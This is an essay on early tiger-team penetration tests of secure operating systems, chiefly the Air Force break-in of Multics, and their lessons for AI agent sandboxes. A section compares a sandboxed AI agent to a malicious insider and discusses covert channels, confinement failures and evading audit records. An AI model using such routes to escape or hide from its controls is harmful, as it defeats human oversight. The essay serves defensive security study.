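# Tiger-team penetration tests of secure operating systems and what they imply for AI sandboxes

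## Time-sharing computers, tiger teams and what a design review checks

In computer security, a tiger team is an authorised group that tries to break a system's protection to show its weaknesses. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, tiger teams attacked the time-sharing operating systems on which the US military ran, or hoped to run, classified work. They usually succeeded, and they broke the protection of Multics even though its designers had made security a basic goal. An attempt like this to break a working system's protection under agreed rules is called a penetration test. In a design review, by contrast, reviewers judge a system's security from its documents, specifications and architecture, without attacking the running system.

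The difference matters again because developers now run AI agents inside sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside them. A sandbox can look sound when described, and the old penetration studies are evidence of how much to trust such a design before anyone has attacked it.

### One machine, many clearances

Early computers ran programs in batches, one after another. Users handed in punched cards and came back later for the output. Time-sharing let several people work at once from terminals in different rooms or buildings, and the processor switched between them so fast that they each seemed to have the machine to themselves. By 1963 a system at MIT could serve up to 24 users. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) point out in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that time-sharing also put different users' programs and data in main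 memory at the same time, while the users were out of sight of the operators and of each other.

Hardware and software now had to provide the separation that walls and locked doors had provided before. Processors usually have two modes. In user mode, the hardware restricts a program to the memory assigned to it. In privileged mode, also called supervisor state, that restriction does not apply. The operating system runs in privileged mode because it has to manage every user's memory, files and devices, and user programs call it to do what they cannot do themselves. So a user who can trick the operating system into a wrong action, or get his own code to run in privileged mode, may gain access to everything on the machine.

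Universities could accept this because they mostly wanted to stop one program from accidentally overwriting another, but the armed services needed stronger protection. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a computer conference in 1967 that programs "must be considered to be hostile" and that a machine holding secrets had to block illegal reading as well as illegal writing. Several memory-protection schemes then on sale blocked only writing.

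The military had trouble sharing computers because its users did not all hold the same security clearance. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a history of the government's later criteria for certifying secure systems, describes two Air Force cases. The Military Airlift Command ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission, and it wanted people with no clearance to keep using the same computers. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers cleared for Secret to build models that analysts would then apply to Top Secret data. A system that can hold several levels of classified information and serve users of different clearances at the same time is called "multilevel secure", and no vendor had one to sell.

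*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel convened for the Air Force, put the cost of avoiding the problem at about $100 million a year. That covered buying duplicate computers, running classified jobs at night with the terminals disconnected, clearing out a machine between jobs, fitting encryption equipment to every remote terminal, and vetting all users to the level of the most secret item on the system. The panel started from a bill of $347 million a year for staff, equipment and physical security, and judged that these practices raised the cost of an average system by around 40 per cent. If the $347 million already includes that increase, the increase comes to $99 million, which is presumably how the panel reached its round figure. The estimate was rough, with increases for individual systems ranging from 10 per cent to over 100 per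 cent, and the panel was asking for money to build the alternative.

### The Ware and Anderson reports

The Pentagon's first systematic study of computer security was the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), known as the Ware report after Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, who chaired the task force behind it. The task force concluded that existing technology could make a system acceptably secure in a closed environment, where cleared users work at physically protected consoles over protected circuits. Existing technology could not secure a system in an open environment, where some users have no clearance and work at unprotected consoles over unprotected lines. The task force added that software safeguards alone were never sufficient. It asked for a technical body to certify systems, but warned that certification was a new field in which expertise was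 scarce.

The Airlift Command learned from this that it could not have the system it wanted, but not how to build one. Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a recent doctorate from MIT, complained that Ware's group had offered almost no solutions. In 1972 he commissioned the panel whose report James P. Anderson wrote. Several of its members, including Anderson, had served under Ware.

Anderson's panel considered attacks by insiders, whereas security until then had meant keeping outsiders away from the machine and its data. The panel's "malicious user" has a legitimate account and the right to write and run programs, and he uses them to subvert the operating system from within. Anderson argued that commercial systems had no defence against him because their designers had only considered a "benign environment", in which any apparent violation must be an accident, and had built controls to contain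 mistakes.

The origin of the name "tiger team" is unclear. According to one account, the military first used it for teams that tested the security of bases and other installations. The earliest firmly dated definition is from 1964, when Walter C. Williams, an engineer at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center, described "a team of undomesticated and uninhibited technical specialists" who would hunt down every possible source of failure in a spacecraft subsystem. How the phrase passed into computing is not well documented. By 1967, Rand had already tested some early time-sharing systems for the government by trying to circumvent their controls. Slayton (2021), in *What Is a Cyber Warrior?*, finds that US intelligence organisations tested several of the most advanced systems of the late 1960s and early 1970s by trying to take control of them, and always succeeded. Her sources include Anderson's report,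 so her finding is not independent of his. Anderson wrote that "none of the known tiger team efforts has failed to date". Neither account would include failed attempts that nobody wrote up.

Still, the panel thought tiger teams were a poor way to establish that a system was secure. The result depends heavily on who is on the team. A break-in proves that a flaw exists, but if the team fails, Anderson wrote, one can say only that the system's state of security is unknown.

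Repairing the flaws a team had found did not help much either. The panel estimated that one person who knew a typical system could find and exploit a flaw within a month, for under $3,000 including computer time. If the manufacturer first repaired every known flaw, the estimate rose to three months and $8,000. Even this may have overstated how much repairs helped. After one successful penetration of a large system, the user and the manufacturer spent ten to fifteen man-years making and testing more than 250 changes to the operating system. A second attempt then succeeded in less than one man-week.

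The panel's remedy was to start again from a principle, the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what its user may do. It must meet three conditions:

- nobody can tamper with it;
- it is always invoked, so that no access goes round it;
- it is small enough for analysis and testing that are known to be complete.

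Anderson applied the conditions to a real machine that failed them, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran in supervisor state with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the reference monitor would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. The panel also thought the success of several penetration exercises was enough to show that the system was not tamper-proof.

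A security kernel is the small part of an operating system that implements the reference monitor. If the kernel is correct, mistakes elsewhere in the system don't endanger the secrets. The idea had a forerunner in ADEPT-50, an experimental time-sharing system for classified work. According to Weissman's *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, one of its aims was to build the security mechanism as an isolated portion that people could check for correctness. Anderson's panel estimated that redesigning a system around a kernel would cost more than $10 million, and it listed the cost of penetrating the result as "blocked". That entry was a forecast, because nobody had yet built such a system or tested one with a tiger team.

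### Confinement and covert channels

A reference monitor decides who may read or change what. The year after Anderson's report, Butler Lampson of Xerox's Palo Alto research centre described a problem that remains even when every such decision is correct (*A Note on the Confinement Problem*, 1973). A customer runs a program, the "service", that belongs to someone he does not trust. Access controls can keep the service away from files he has not given it. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from sending its owner the data that the customer has given it. If the service computes badly, the customer has wrong answers as evidence, but he will generally see no sign of a leak.

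Lampson sorted the leaks by the kind of path they take. Storage channels are things the operating system maintains that the service can write and an outsider can read, a file being the obvious one. Legitimate channels are outputs that the owner is supposed to get, such as the bill for the service, in which a dishonest program could encode a few bits. Covert channels are not meant for communication at all. A program that varies how hard it works the machine changes the speed at which other programs run, and one of those can be watching. (Later writers use the term more loosely and count storage channels as covert too.)

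Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson thought it quite impractical because a program that can't call on anything outside itself can do very little. Even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can carry a signal, so the customer has to trust the operating system to block every channel. Lampson believed this was possible in principle, but he doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where closing a channel would take too many resources, he proposed limiting how much information can pass through it.

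Checks that look for broken parts can miss a covert channel, because each component can pass its test while the system still leaks information. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, such a channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

### Walker's layers

Anderson's panel divided the certification of a system into two steps, proving that the model is secure and then demonstrating that the system as built corresponds to the model. Stephen Walker, who directed computer security research funding at the Pentagon's research agency ARPA before moving to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, later gave a much finer breakdown in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980). It lists seven layers at which a secure operating system can go wrong, with a way of checking each and a rating of its relative risk.

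| Layer | What can go wrong | How to check it | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security policy | The rules do not meet the organisation's needs | Review | Moderate |
| System specification | The description of a module allows something the policy forbids | Security assertions for each module | High |
| Source code | The code departs from the specification | Manual or interactive validation against the specification | High |
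| Machine code | The compiler translates the source code wrongly | Compiler testing | Moderate |
| Hardware instructions | An instruction does something other than its stated function | Testing, with redundant checks of security-relevant hardware | Low, except for security-related hardware |
| Circuits | Basic logic functions fail | Maintenance testing | Low |
| Device physics | Components do not behave as expected | Maintenance testing | Very low |

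The ratings are one informed official's judgement and were not derived from a count of flaws. He rated specification and source code highest because both are complex and an error in either directly damages the whole system. He rated the compiler only "moderate" in the table, but in the text he calls the step from source code to machine code a serious concern. Proving a compiler correct was beyond the state of the art in 1980, so developers had to rely on testing. Even a layer with a low rating matters, because according to Walker a failure at any layer may compromise the whole system.

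A design review covers the top two rows. It is useful because those rows include one of the two layers that Walker rated high-risk, and because any code that faithfully follows a flawed policy or specification will have the same flaw. But the reviewers don't see the other high-risk layer, the source code, or anything beneath it, so they have to trust that the developers built the system as designed. Reading the code as well is a separate and much larger job, as the size of GCOS III suggests.

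The table also has no row for how a particular site sets up its system, meaning the options its operators chose, the updates they installed and the other software they connected. Walker insisted, though, that an authority might approve a system in one environment and find it unacceptable in another. A review of the general design will not show whether the system is acceptable at a particular site.

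Covert channels do not fit the table well, because they can exist even when every layer is correct. A reviewer may find one if the specification describes the shared resource that carries the signal, but cannot find a timing channel from a specification that leaves out timing. In practice, people settled for the kind of limits Lampson had suggested. Walker mentions one user who decided to accept covert channels about as fast as a teletype but not any as fast as a line printer.

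A penetration test targets the combined result of all the layers in the table, including the settings, so a flaw at any level can give the team a way in. Its coverage is incomplete because the team finds only what its members think of trying. By the late 1970s penetrators had long lists of typical flaws and programs that searched for them automatically. Walker still held that a clean result could not show a system to be trustworthy, because there would always be one more undiscovered flaw.

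### Why AI agents invite the comparison

An AI agent in a sandbox is in the same position as Anderson's malicious user. Its operator has legitimately given it an account, some files and some tools, and only the sandbox's controls separate it from the rest of the machine and the network. Building locks and login passwords can't contain the agent, because it is already past them. The tiger teams that broke the early systems worked from much the same position, as users with permission to run programs.

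How closely the comparison fits depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Anderson observed that a malicious user becomes more dangerous the more programming he can do. The panel thought that existing machines could safely serve users of mixed clearance who could only send queries to a database, provided the machine did nothing else and trustworthy people had written its software. It found no existing system that could safely serve users of mixed clearance who wrote their own programs. A language model that can only return text is closer to the first kind of user, while an agent that writes and runs code, which is what makes it useful for software work, is the second kind.

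Lampson's problem carries over even more directly, because it already concerned an untrusted program working on someone else's data. People concerned with AI had noticed the relevance of this literature by 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, published the interview *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*. The interviewer asked Schell for cases in which researchers had started on a security problem a decade or two before it became pressing, and suggested the confinement problem as an example.

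All of this applies even if the agent does not want to escape. Peters's statement that programs must be considered hostile was a rule for designers. Most programs on those machines were presumably harmless, but a designer could not tell in advance which ones were not. A developer who relies on an agent's good training to keep it within bounds is again assuming a benign environment, and the controls built on that assumption in the 1960s were good for catching accidents.

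## The Air Force penetration of Multics, 1972 to 1974

Designers at MIT conceived Multics in 1965 as a "computer utility", one large machine that would serve many unrelated customers. Because some customers would have conflicting interests, the designers aimed from the start to protect them from each other. By the early 1970s Honeywell was selling the system. Between March 1972 and June 1973, a small Air Force tiger team tested whether the running system met its design goals, and took control of it in several separate ways.

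Roger Schell, the major who had commissioned Anderson's panel, led the team and wrote its report with Paul Karger, a second lieutenant. The Air Force released it in June 1974 as *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), with listings of the attack programs in the appendices. The managers of other penetrated systems generally restricted such reports, so outsiders mostly had to take a tiger team's success on trust. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprinted the text without the listings and added an account of how the work was done.

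### Why the Air Force attacked a system it wanted to buy

The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon still had no multilevel secure system. An Air Force study finished in February 1972 identified Multics as a candidate. Its hardware already checked references to data, and its protection rings could shield a reference monitor from tampering. Karger and Schell therefore thought Multics might be "securable", meaning that engineers could build a reference monitor into it without fundamentally changing what users saw.

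The Air Force proposed a research project to improve the security of Multics, but Honeywell declined because it thought the system was already secure enough. According to Karger and Schell, the Air Force carried out the penetration study to provide evidence that Multics was not. Karger and Schell therefore had an interest in finding flaws. Their descriptions of the flaws may be slanted, but there is little reason to doubt that the flaws existed, because the two men demonstrated them on working machines.

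The system's designers had promised less security than Honeywell now believed it had. They warned in a 1965 paper that "Multics does not safeguard against sustained and intelligently conceived espionage". By the time the system reached its users, the developers had grown more confident. Van Vleck, who was one of them, recalls in *B2 Security Evaluation* that they expected the architecture and careful coding together to solve the security problem adequately, but that, as it turned out, they "had a long way to go".

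### The hypothesis and the ground rules

Karger and Schell started from the hypothesis that the basic design of Multics was sound but that its builders had implemented it ad hoc. If so, the hardware, software and procedural controls that the system relied on should all have weaknesses. The team had less than half a man-month of effort available per month, so it aimed to find only one weakness in each kind of control. It did not search systematically and never examined input and output, process management or the administrative interfaces, so the number of flaws it found does not show how many there were.

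The team used two installations of the Honeywell 645, the processor on which Multics then ran. One was at the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in upstate New York, and the other was at MIT, where the Multics developers worked. The team would suspect a weakness in some general area, check that it existed, and experiment with it at Rome. They tried the attack at MIT only after it worked reliably at Rome, because a crash at MIT might reveal what they were doing.

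At MIT the team tried to work as a foreign agent would, by reading or changing sensitive data without the staff noticing, but it had a rule against doing any real harm. Karger and Schell kept the listings of their attack programs, and any passwords they recovered, in a safe approved for Top Secret material, although nothing in the safe was classified. They kept the programs encrypted except when using them, and delayed publication until the flaws had been repaired. The Air Force's contracts for computer time said it was for security testing. For several years afterwards, people contacted Karger and Schell when the MIT system crashed without explanation, in case the team had left something behind. Karger and Schell say it had not.

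### How Multics separated its users

Multics kept all programs and data in units called segments. Each segment had an access control list naming the users who could read, write or execute it. When a user opened a segment, the most privileged part of the operating system consulted this list and recorded the permitted kinds of access in a table. The processor was then supposed to check every reference to the segment against the table.

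Eight protection rings, numbered 0 to 7, added levels of privilege. The core of the operating system ran in ring 0, and ordinary users' programs usually ran in ring 4. A program in an outer ring could call ring 0 only through approved entry points, known as gates.

The 645 processor had no hardware for rings, however, so the developers had to simulate them in software. The processor had only the two usual modes, and it checked no permissions in the privileged one, called master mode. By convention, the developers allowed code to run in master mode only within ring 0.

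### The hardware check lost in a field modification

Every other protection in Multics depended on the processor checking permissions correctly. To see how often that hardware failed, the team wrote a program called the subverter, which ran in the background of an ordinary session. About once a minute it tried something the machine should have refused, such as writing to a segment without permission or using a privileged instruction.

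The subverter ran on the MIT machine for 1,100 hours over a year. It attempted 22 kinds of test, each between about 2,100 and 3,500 times. It detected no failure of a security-related component, but it found an undocumented instruction, which seemed harmless, and an error in the design of the hardware.

The error involved an instruction that tells the processor to execute another instruction stored elsewhere. In one unusual arrangement, the processor executed the second instruction without checking whether the user had permission to access the data. Honeywell told the team informally that the error came from a field modification, a change engineers made to the MIT machine after installation and then to the processors at all other sites. The team could not establish the exact cause because it lacked a complete schematic of the 645.

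Karger and Schell blamed careless engineering. The design rule, that the hardware must check every reference to a segment, was sound. But anyone who judged the machine by that rule would have missed the flaw, because the engineers had introduced it while modifying equipment already in use. Routine maintenance tests would not have caught it either, because they detect parts that have stopped working, and every part was working as the modified circuit dictated. The subverter caught the error because its programmers had deliberately included complicated, rarely used forms of instruction, which they knew from experience were prone to mistakes.

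### Flaws in the software

The team had planned to find one software flaw and found three. One was in the argument checker, a program that made up for the missing ring hardware. When a user's program calls ring 0, it often supplies a pointer, the address where ring 0 should put its answer. Ring 0 can write to places that the user cannot, so a malicious user might supply the address of protected data and have ring 0 overwrite it. To prevent this, the checker followed each pointer and confirmed that the caller had permission to use the location it led to.

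The programmers had the software copy the list of pointers into ring 0 before checking it, so that a program running on another processor could not alter the list after the check. But they overlooked pointers that the processor itself altered each time it followed them. Such a pointer could lead to a permitted location when the checker followed it and to a forbidden one when ring 0 used it a moment later. Karger and Schell thought that checking pointers in software was sound on a machine without ring hardware, and blamed the flaw on an ad hoc implementation.

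The team identified this flaw in February 1973. MIT happened to remove it from its own system with a change that same month, so the team confirmed it at Rome, which still ran the older version. MIT's repair rejected every pointer that carried any modifier. Karger and Schell called this "rather brute force" and said that it left the general problem unsolved. They seem to have been right, since Van Vleck reports that MIT researchers audited the operating system in 1973 for cases where something could change after it was checked but before it was used, and found at least eight exploitable flaws. These were easy to fix once found, by having ring 0 procedures copy what they received before using it.

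Another flaw came from an attempt to make the system faster. When a user's program made an error such as dividing by zero, a module called the signaller reported it to the program. The signaller needed master mode for part of its work, so under the original convention it belonged in ring 0. But crossing into ring 0 and back was slow on a machine that simulated rings in software, so the designers let the signaller run in the user's ring and keep its master-mode privilege.

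They had considered whether this was safe. The hardware let other programs enter a master-mode module at only one point, and code at that point was meant to reject improper calls. Someone also proposed a special audit of all master-mode code in the user's ring, but nobody carried it out.

The protective code was inadequate for its new role because its programmers had written it to catch accidental bad calls from within ring 0, where no caller was malicious. When it rejected a call, it relied on a value that an ordinary user could set. A user could therefore crash the whole system or make the processor continue at a place of his choosing while still in master mode. Karger and Schell attributed the oversight to the fact that the flaw required two conditions. The code trusted a value it could not check, and it ran with master-mode privilege in a ring where users might be hostile. Developers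 who looked at only one of these conditions were unlikely to see the danger.

The team identified the flaw in June 1972. Its first attempt to exploit the flaw crashed the system because the team was working from an out-of-date program listing. The maintenance staff attributed the crash to a disk read error and did not suspect an attack.

The remaining software flaw arose because the developers removed a restriction. The processor had a register, a small store inside the processor, that pointed to the start of a user's working storage. In the early design, only master-mode code could change this register, so programmers working on ring 0 could assume that it always pointed to a safe place to write. After the release of Multics, the developers realised that the restriction made some programming languages extremely difficult to implement, and they lifted it.

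The developers knew that code throughout ring 0 still depended on the old rule, so they began an audit to find it. They never finished, and most of the few problems they identified went unrepaired until much later. Ring 0 held about 44,000 lines of code in 1974, by Van Vleck's figure, and the Air Force team guessed correctly that an audit of that much code would have missed something. The protective code in the signaller still depended on the old rule, which let a user write into storage that only master-mode code should have been able to change.

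The team used this flaw at Rome in September 1972 without crashing the system. For the attack on MIT the next month, someone had to retype the programs by hand because telecommunications between the two sites were poor. A typing mistake crashed the MIT system. The team corrected it, but made another error later that day and crashed the system again.

Karger and Schell treated the software flaws as confirmation of their hypothesis that the design was sound and the implementation was not. That is a fair reading of the argument checker flaw. It fits the other two flaws less well, because moving the signaller and unlocking the register were deliberate design changes. If every decision that breaks an original rule counts as "implementation", almost no flaw could count against the design. Still, none of these flaws came from following the original rules. A review of the original documents would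 not have covered the system running by 1972, and the designers' own review of one of the changes had reached the wrong conclusion.

### Procedures that depended on the software

Multics also had procedures for detecting misuse. It recorded every login and told each user when and from which terminal someone had last used his account. Maintenance staff had programs that could inspect or alter any word in memory. Only people named on an access list could use these programs, and the operator's console printed a record of every alteration.

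The software flaws allowed the team to write its own versions of the maintenance programs that had no restrictions and left no printed record. The team could use these to change the user identity that Multics stored for each session and treated as impossible to forge. The penetrator logged in under his own name and then took on the access rights of any user, including the system administrator. The login record showed nothing wrong because he had logged in as himself, and the list of current users still showed his real name.

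Library staff regularly compared the modification dates of the system's own files, which should also have exposed any changes. But Multics had a facility for restoring a file's old date when someone reloaded it from a backup tape, and the team used it to put back the original date after changing a file. Only maintenance staff were supposed to have access to this facility. The team could impersonate them but did not need to, because the developers had given ordinary users with their own backup tapes the same access.

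The team copied the password file for the sake of completeness. Karger and Schell thought it had little value to a penetrator who was already inside, because someone who can read the most closely guarded file on a system can almost certainly read the others. Multics stored the passwords in scrambled form, but a companion volume to the Air Force report showed how to reverse the scrambling. Van Vleck, who wrote the scrambling code, gives his account in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*. His code treated each password as a number, squared it, and discarded some of the digits. A compiler bug made the squares incorrect, which complicated the team's work, but the team still had to try only a few hundred possibilities for each password. At a meeting in a Honeywell conference room, the team handed Van Vleck a slip of paper with his password on it.

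The team also used its access to plant trap doors in the system's code. Karger and Schell concluded that controls over passwords and auditing were only "security blankets" as long as the underlying hardware and software did not work. The procedural weaknesses were mostly consequences of the hardware and software weaknesses, because the procedures depended on ring 0 to protect identities and records, and it did not.

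### What the penetrations cost

The report gives the cost of seven tasks. "Finding" a flaw usually meant reading program listings, "confirming" it meant using it crudely to get unauthorised access to information, and "exploiting" it meant writing programs that made it convenient to use.

| Task | Finding (man-hours) | Confirming (man-hours) | Exploiting (man-hours) | Total (man-hours) | Computer time |
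|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware check | 60 | 5 | 8 | 73 | $280 |
| Argument checker | 1 | 5 | 24 | 30 | $330 |
| Signaller outside ring 0 | 0.5 | 2 | none | 2.5 | $20 |
| Unlocked register | 0.5 | 8 | 80 | 88.5 | $550 |
| Forged user identity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | $120 |
| Trap door | 5 | 8 | 5 | 18 | $80 |
| Password file | 1 | 5 | 24 | 30 | $180 |
| **Total** | **73** | **38** | **146** | **257** | **$1,560** |

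Finding the weaknesses took 73 man-hours, with 60 spent on the hardware flaw and 13 on the other six tasks. The three software flaws took two hours in total to find. The whole effort took 257 man-hours, but more than half of that went into making the attacks convenient, so an attacker content with crude methods could have managed with 111.

These figures are estimates, because nobody kept accounts during the study. Karger and Schell said the true costs were no higher and probably somewhat lower. The table leaves out the work of writing the subverter and reversing the password scrambling, which they did not count as directly related to penetrating the system.

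It also leaves out the time a penetrator would need to learn about Multics. The authors estimated that the work required the skill of a recent computer science graduate with moderate knowledge of the published design and nine months' experience as a Multics programmer. The penetrator also needed the program listings, which were public, and another Multics system to practise on. Gaining the programming experience would have taken a newcomer much longer than the 257 hours, which come to less than seven working weeks.

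In 2002, Karger and Schell responded to a rumour that they had been able to penetrate Multics only because they had special privileged access. Both had worked on Multics at MIT, Schell as a doctoral student and Karger as an undergraduate, but they left the project months before anyone considered the study. They used no privileged accounts on the systems they attacked at MIT and, later, at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. The Air Force bought time on both machines, whose owners routinely sold it, and any user at MIT could read the source code. The team did have privileged accounts at Rome and at the Pentagon, but used them only to show that a penetrator could practise on a duplicate system and to check whether a trap door had reached another site.

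This answers the objection about privileged access. It does not remove the advantage of having helped to build the system, so the table probably understates what the same work would have cost someone new to it. That made little difference to the Air Force, because a foreign intelligence service could afford to train someone or recruit a former developer. Karger and Schell thought such a service would consider even several hundred times their costs nominal.

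### The successor machine

Honeywell was already replacing the 645 with a new processor, the 6180, which implemented protection rings in hardware and closed the flaws the team had reported in the older machine. The MIT researchers Mike Schroeder and Jerry Saltzer published their design for the ring hardware in March 1972, the month the Air Force evaluation began. Van Vleck writes that the team's exploit led them to propose it, but the dates make this doubtful.

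The new machine also had flaws. The first time an Air Force analyst logged in to a 6180, he crashed it by accident. One of the subverter's tests made the processor report the wrong kind of fault, and the software responded by shutting the system down. Karger and Schell thought it reasonable for such new hardware to have problems, but after a cursory look at the software they found several more flaws, any one of which gave access to all the information in the system.

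The team found, confirmed and exploited one of these in less than five man-hours. On the 645, Multics had kept a separate table of segments for each ring. The developers merged these tables into one for the 6180. They overlooked that the gate reserved for system administrators had two entries, only one of which carried the proper restriction. This had not mattered on the 645, because the unrestricted entry was valid only in ring 0. In the merged table, ordinary users could also reach that entry and use it to gain the administrators' powers. As with the unlocked register, the developers had changed one part of the system without finding everything that depended on the old arrangement.

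Another flaw in the 6180 was a missing setting. The hardware could restrict callers to a gate's proper entry points, but nobody had turned this feature on for the gates. An accurate description of the processor would have listed a protection that the running system lacked.

### Honeywell's response

The Air Force briefed Honeywell on the results in the spring of 1973, but a Honeywell press release then gave a very different impression. According to Karger and Schell, it said that the Air Force had found some security problems in Multics, that all of them were fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" the system's security. The Air Force had not certified it, and Honeywell had not obtained the clearance its contract required before publishing the release. It appeared in an internal Honeywell newsletter and in a Phoenix newspaper. Karger and Schell could not find copies of either in 2002,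 so the details rest on their memory.

On 14 September 1973 the team used the flaw in the merged table to put an unauthorised message on the operator's console of the 6180 at Honeywell's Phoenix plant. The message quoted the press release. Honeywell did not identify the cause of the flaw until March 1974, six months later. *Fortune* magazine afterwards published an article about the episode that Karger and Schell thought a bit sensationalised, and they barely recognised a textbook's version of it.

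By then Honeywell had agreed to do the security work it had first declined, and it and ARPA paid for the work. Schell recalled decades later that Honeywell's engineers had predicted the new controls would make jobs take four times as long. In his account, the finished version ran slightly faster than the old one because the programmers had also tidied up the code. Honeywell shipped the controls to every customer as part of the standard product.

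### The verdict

Karger and Schell concluded that Multics as implemented was "not certifiably secure and cannot be used in an open use multi-level system". They also judged its security design principles significantly better than those of other systems of the time. Multics could therefore serve users cleared for Secret and Top Secret together in a benign environment, and engineers could develop it into a certifiably secure system for open use.

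Karger and Schell rated Multics above other systems because of how it was organised. Its developers could tell which parts mattered for security, so a thorough review was worth doing. Karger and Schell thought that a similar review of IBM's OS/360 or Honeywell's GCOS, where security functions were scattered through the whole operating system, would be "a literally endless task". Their comparison does not mean that Multics was harder to break into. The most time-consuming flaw took 88.5 hours, or about half a working month, while Anderson's panel had allowed a month for a typical system. Both figures are rough, but they give no sign that the better design made an attack take longer.

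In a benign environment, an authority has decided that all users are trustworthy enough not to attack the system. At the Pentagon, this meant that everyone had at least a Secret clearance. In an open environment, some users may be malicious. Multics was approved for a benign environment on the expectation that its users would not attack it, so the approval was not evidence that it could withstand an attack.

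The report's abstract says that Multics could support benign use "as implemented today", but the body says it would first need a classification label on every segment, directory and process, and "an earnest review" of the operating system to find further vulnerabilities. Open use would require restructuring the operating system around a security kernel.

Much of the protection planned for the Pentagon system was to come from outside the computer. *Design for Multics Security Enhancements* (Whitmore, Bensoussan and colleagues, 1973) describes the plan, which was developed by a joint team that included Schell and Karger. The central computer would be in an area controlled to the Top Secret level. Every room with a terminal would have the same level of physical protection, even if its users were cleared only for Secret, and encrypted lines would connect the terminals to the computer. Only the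 operators could mount tapes and disks.

Whitmore and colleagues based the software design on the "non-malicious" user. They assumed that nobody with an account would make a concerted effort to get round the controls, and they did not claim that the system could withstand penetration. They left out a general defence against Trojan horses, which are useful-looking programs with a hidden harmful function, because all the users would have clearances. The system would have to pass an approval test before installation, but the test would only show that the controls existed.

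The Data Services Center later installed six Multics systems, and Van Vleck reports that two of them held information at more than one level of classification. With the new controls, Multics eventually earned a B2 rating from the government's computer security center. The Pentagon systems that processed classified information still ran in a secure environment where every user had a clearance.

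## Other penetration studies, 1970 to 1981

The attack on Multics is the best documented of the period, but it concerns one system, and the two people who wrote the report had both helped to build it. In the same decade, the Air Force tested several commercial machines, a California contractor tested other systems for clients, and two university classes ran tests as coursework. Some of their accounts are much more detailed than others, but they give some idea of whether Multics was unusual.

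### The flaw hypothesis method

The Multics team worked informally, suspecting a weakness and then checking for it. The System Development Corporation (SDC), a non-profit offshoot of Rand, developed the flaw hypothesis method, a procedure that other people could follow. Clark Weissman, who had designed the security of ADEPT-50 there, described it in a 1973 report, and his colleague Richard Linde discussed it in a 1975 conference paper. Weissman (1995) gave the Navy a fuller account in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, drawing on twenty years of results.

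The team begins by learning how the system works and agreeing on the terms of the test. It decides where the simulated attacker starts, such as an ordinary user's account, and when the test should end. According to Weissman, most tests stop when the money or the people run out.

The team then generates hypotheses, which are suspected flaws. Its members go through the design together and write each one on a one-page sheet, with estimates of how likely the flaw is to exist, how much damage it would do, and how much work it would take to check. Weissman lists ten productive sources of ideas, starting with flaws that similar systems have had. Others include parts of the design that nobody can explain clearly, interfaces for which nobody was responsible, and prohibitions in the manual with no explanation of what happens if a user ignores them. Coding errors come last, and Weissman thought them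 unpromising to search for because many are typing mistakes that follow no logic.

A team that follows this method looks hardest where the design is vague, so it will tend to miss simple coding errors. Its results are therefore a poor guide to whether designs or implementations fail more often.

To confirm a suspected flaw, a tester first thinks it through, then checks it against the program listings and documents, and runs a test on the machine only if doubt remains. Most suspected flaws don't need a live test. Live tests take time to write and can damage the system, but they are often the fastest way to settle a question about timing. One person gets through ten to twenty sheets a month.

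The team then generalises from each confirmed flaw, forming new hypotheses by asking why the flaw exists and where else the same cause may have produced flaws. In one IBM system, SDC traced a simple coding error to a macro, a piece of code that programmers insert by name wherever they need it, and the error appeared in many places. The team also looks for flaws that do little harm separately but give an attacker control of the machine when combined.

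Weissman includes a final stage, recommending repairs. For a system with weak security, he expected four people working for six months to write about 1,000 sheets, check the 400 most pressing, and confirm 50 to 100 flaws. He advised against going on longer because the work wore people out.

SDC had organised the search for flaws, but people still had to do it manually. Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974), in *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, called the techniques of the day "quite primitive" because they consisted mainly of reading source code by hand. The University of California, Davis, still teaches the method, as the outline of its *Lecture 23* (2026) shows.

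### GCOS and the OS/360 family

Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, described the Air Force tests he had taken part in. In each test, the tiger team worked as a legitimate user with access to only a small part of the machine's information and found serious weaknesses within hours or days.

Three of the tests concerned GCOS, the operating system that Anderson's panel had used as its example of a failed reference monitor. The Air Staff used one GCOS machine at the Pentagon for secret work, and some officers wanted to add unsecured terminals to it for unclassified work. The team found that when GCOS checked a password, it left part of the password list in memory, where a user could print it without leaving a trace.

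Some advocates of the idea replied that government designers, who knew more about security, would have avoided such a flaw. An intelligence organisation had put a substantial effort into fixing basically the same system and was confident of the result. The tiger team easily got round the fixes and could reach all the information on that machine, as well as classified information on other computers in the same network. The third GCOS system was for military command and control, and its contract required multilevel security. After an extensive evaluation, the team judged that its flaws were too deep to repair and called it "insecurable".

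These cases are evidence against three beliefs: that a good commercial product would be secure enough, that experts could repair one that wasn't, and that a customer could get security by requiring it in the contract. But Schell gives no dates, team sizes or system versions, and he does not mention any part of GCOS that resisted attack. He was also arguing for work on security kernels, which had recently lost its funding, so he had a reason to choose striking cases.

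There is less public evidence about IBM's OS/360, and the nearest concerns related systems. Schell's team tested an IBM 370 with TSO, a time-sharing option that IBM offered for OS/360 and its successor, OS/VS2. The machine held confidential information about Air Force purchasing decisions, and some of its terminals were in uncontrolled areas. The team only had to request the password file by name, and the system printed every TSO user's password.

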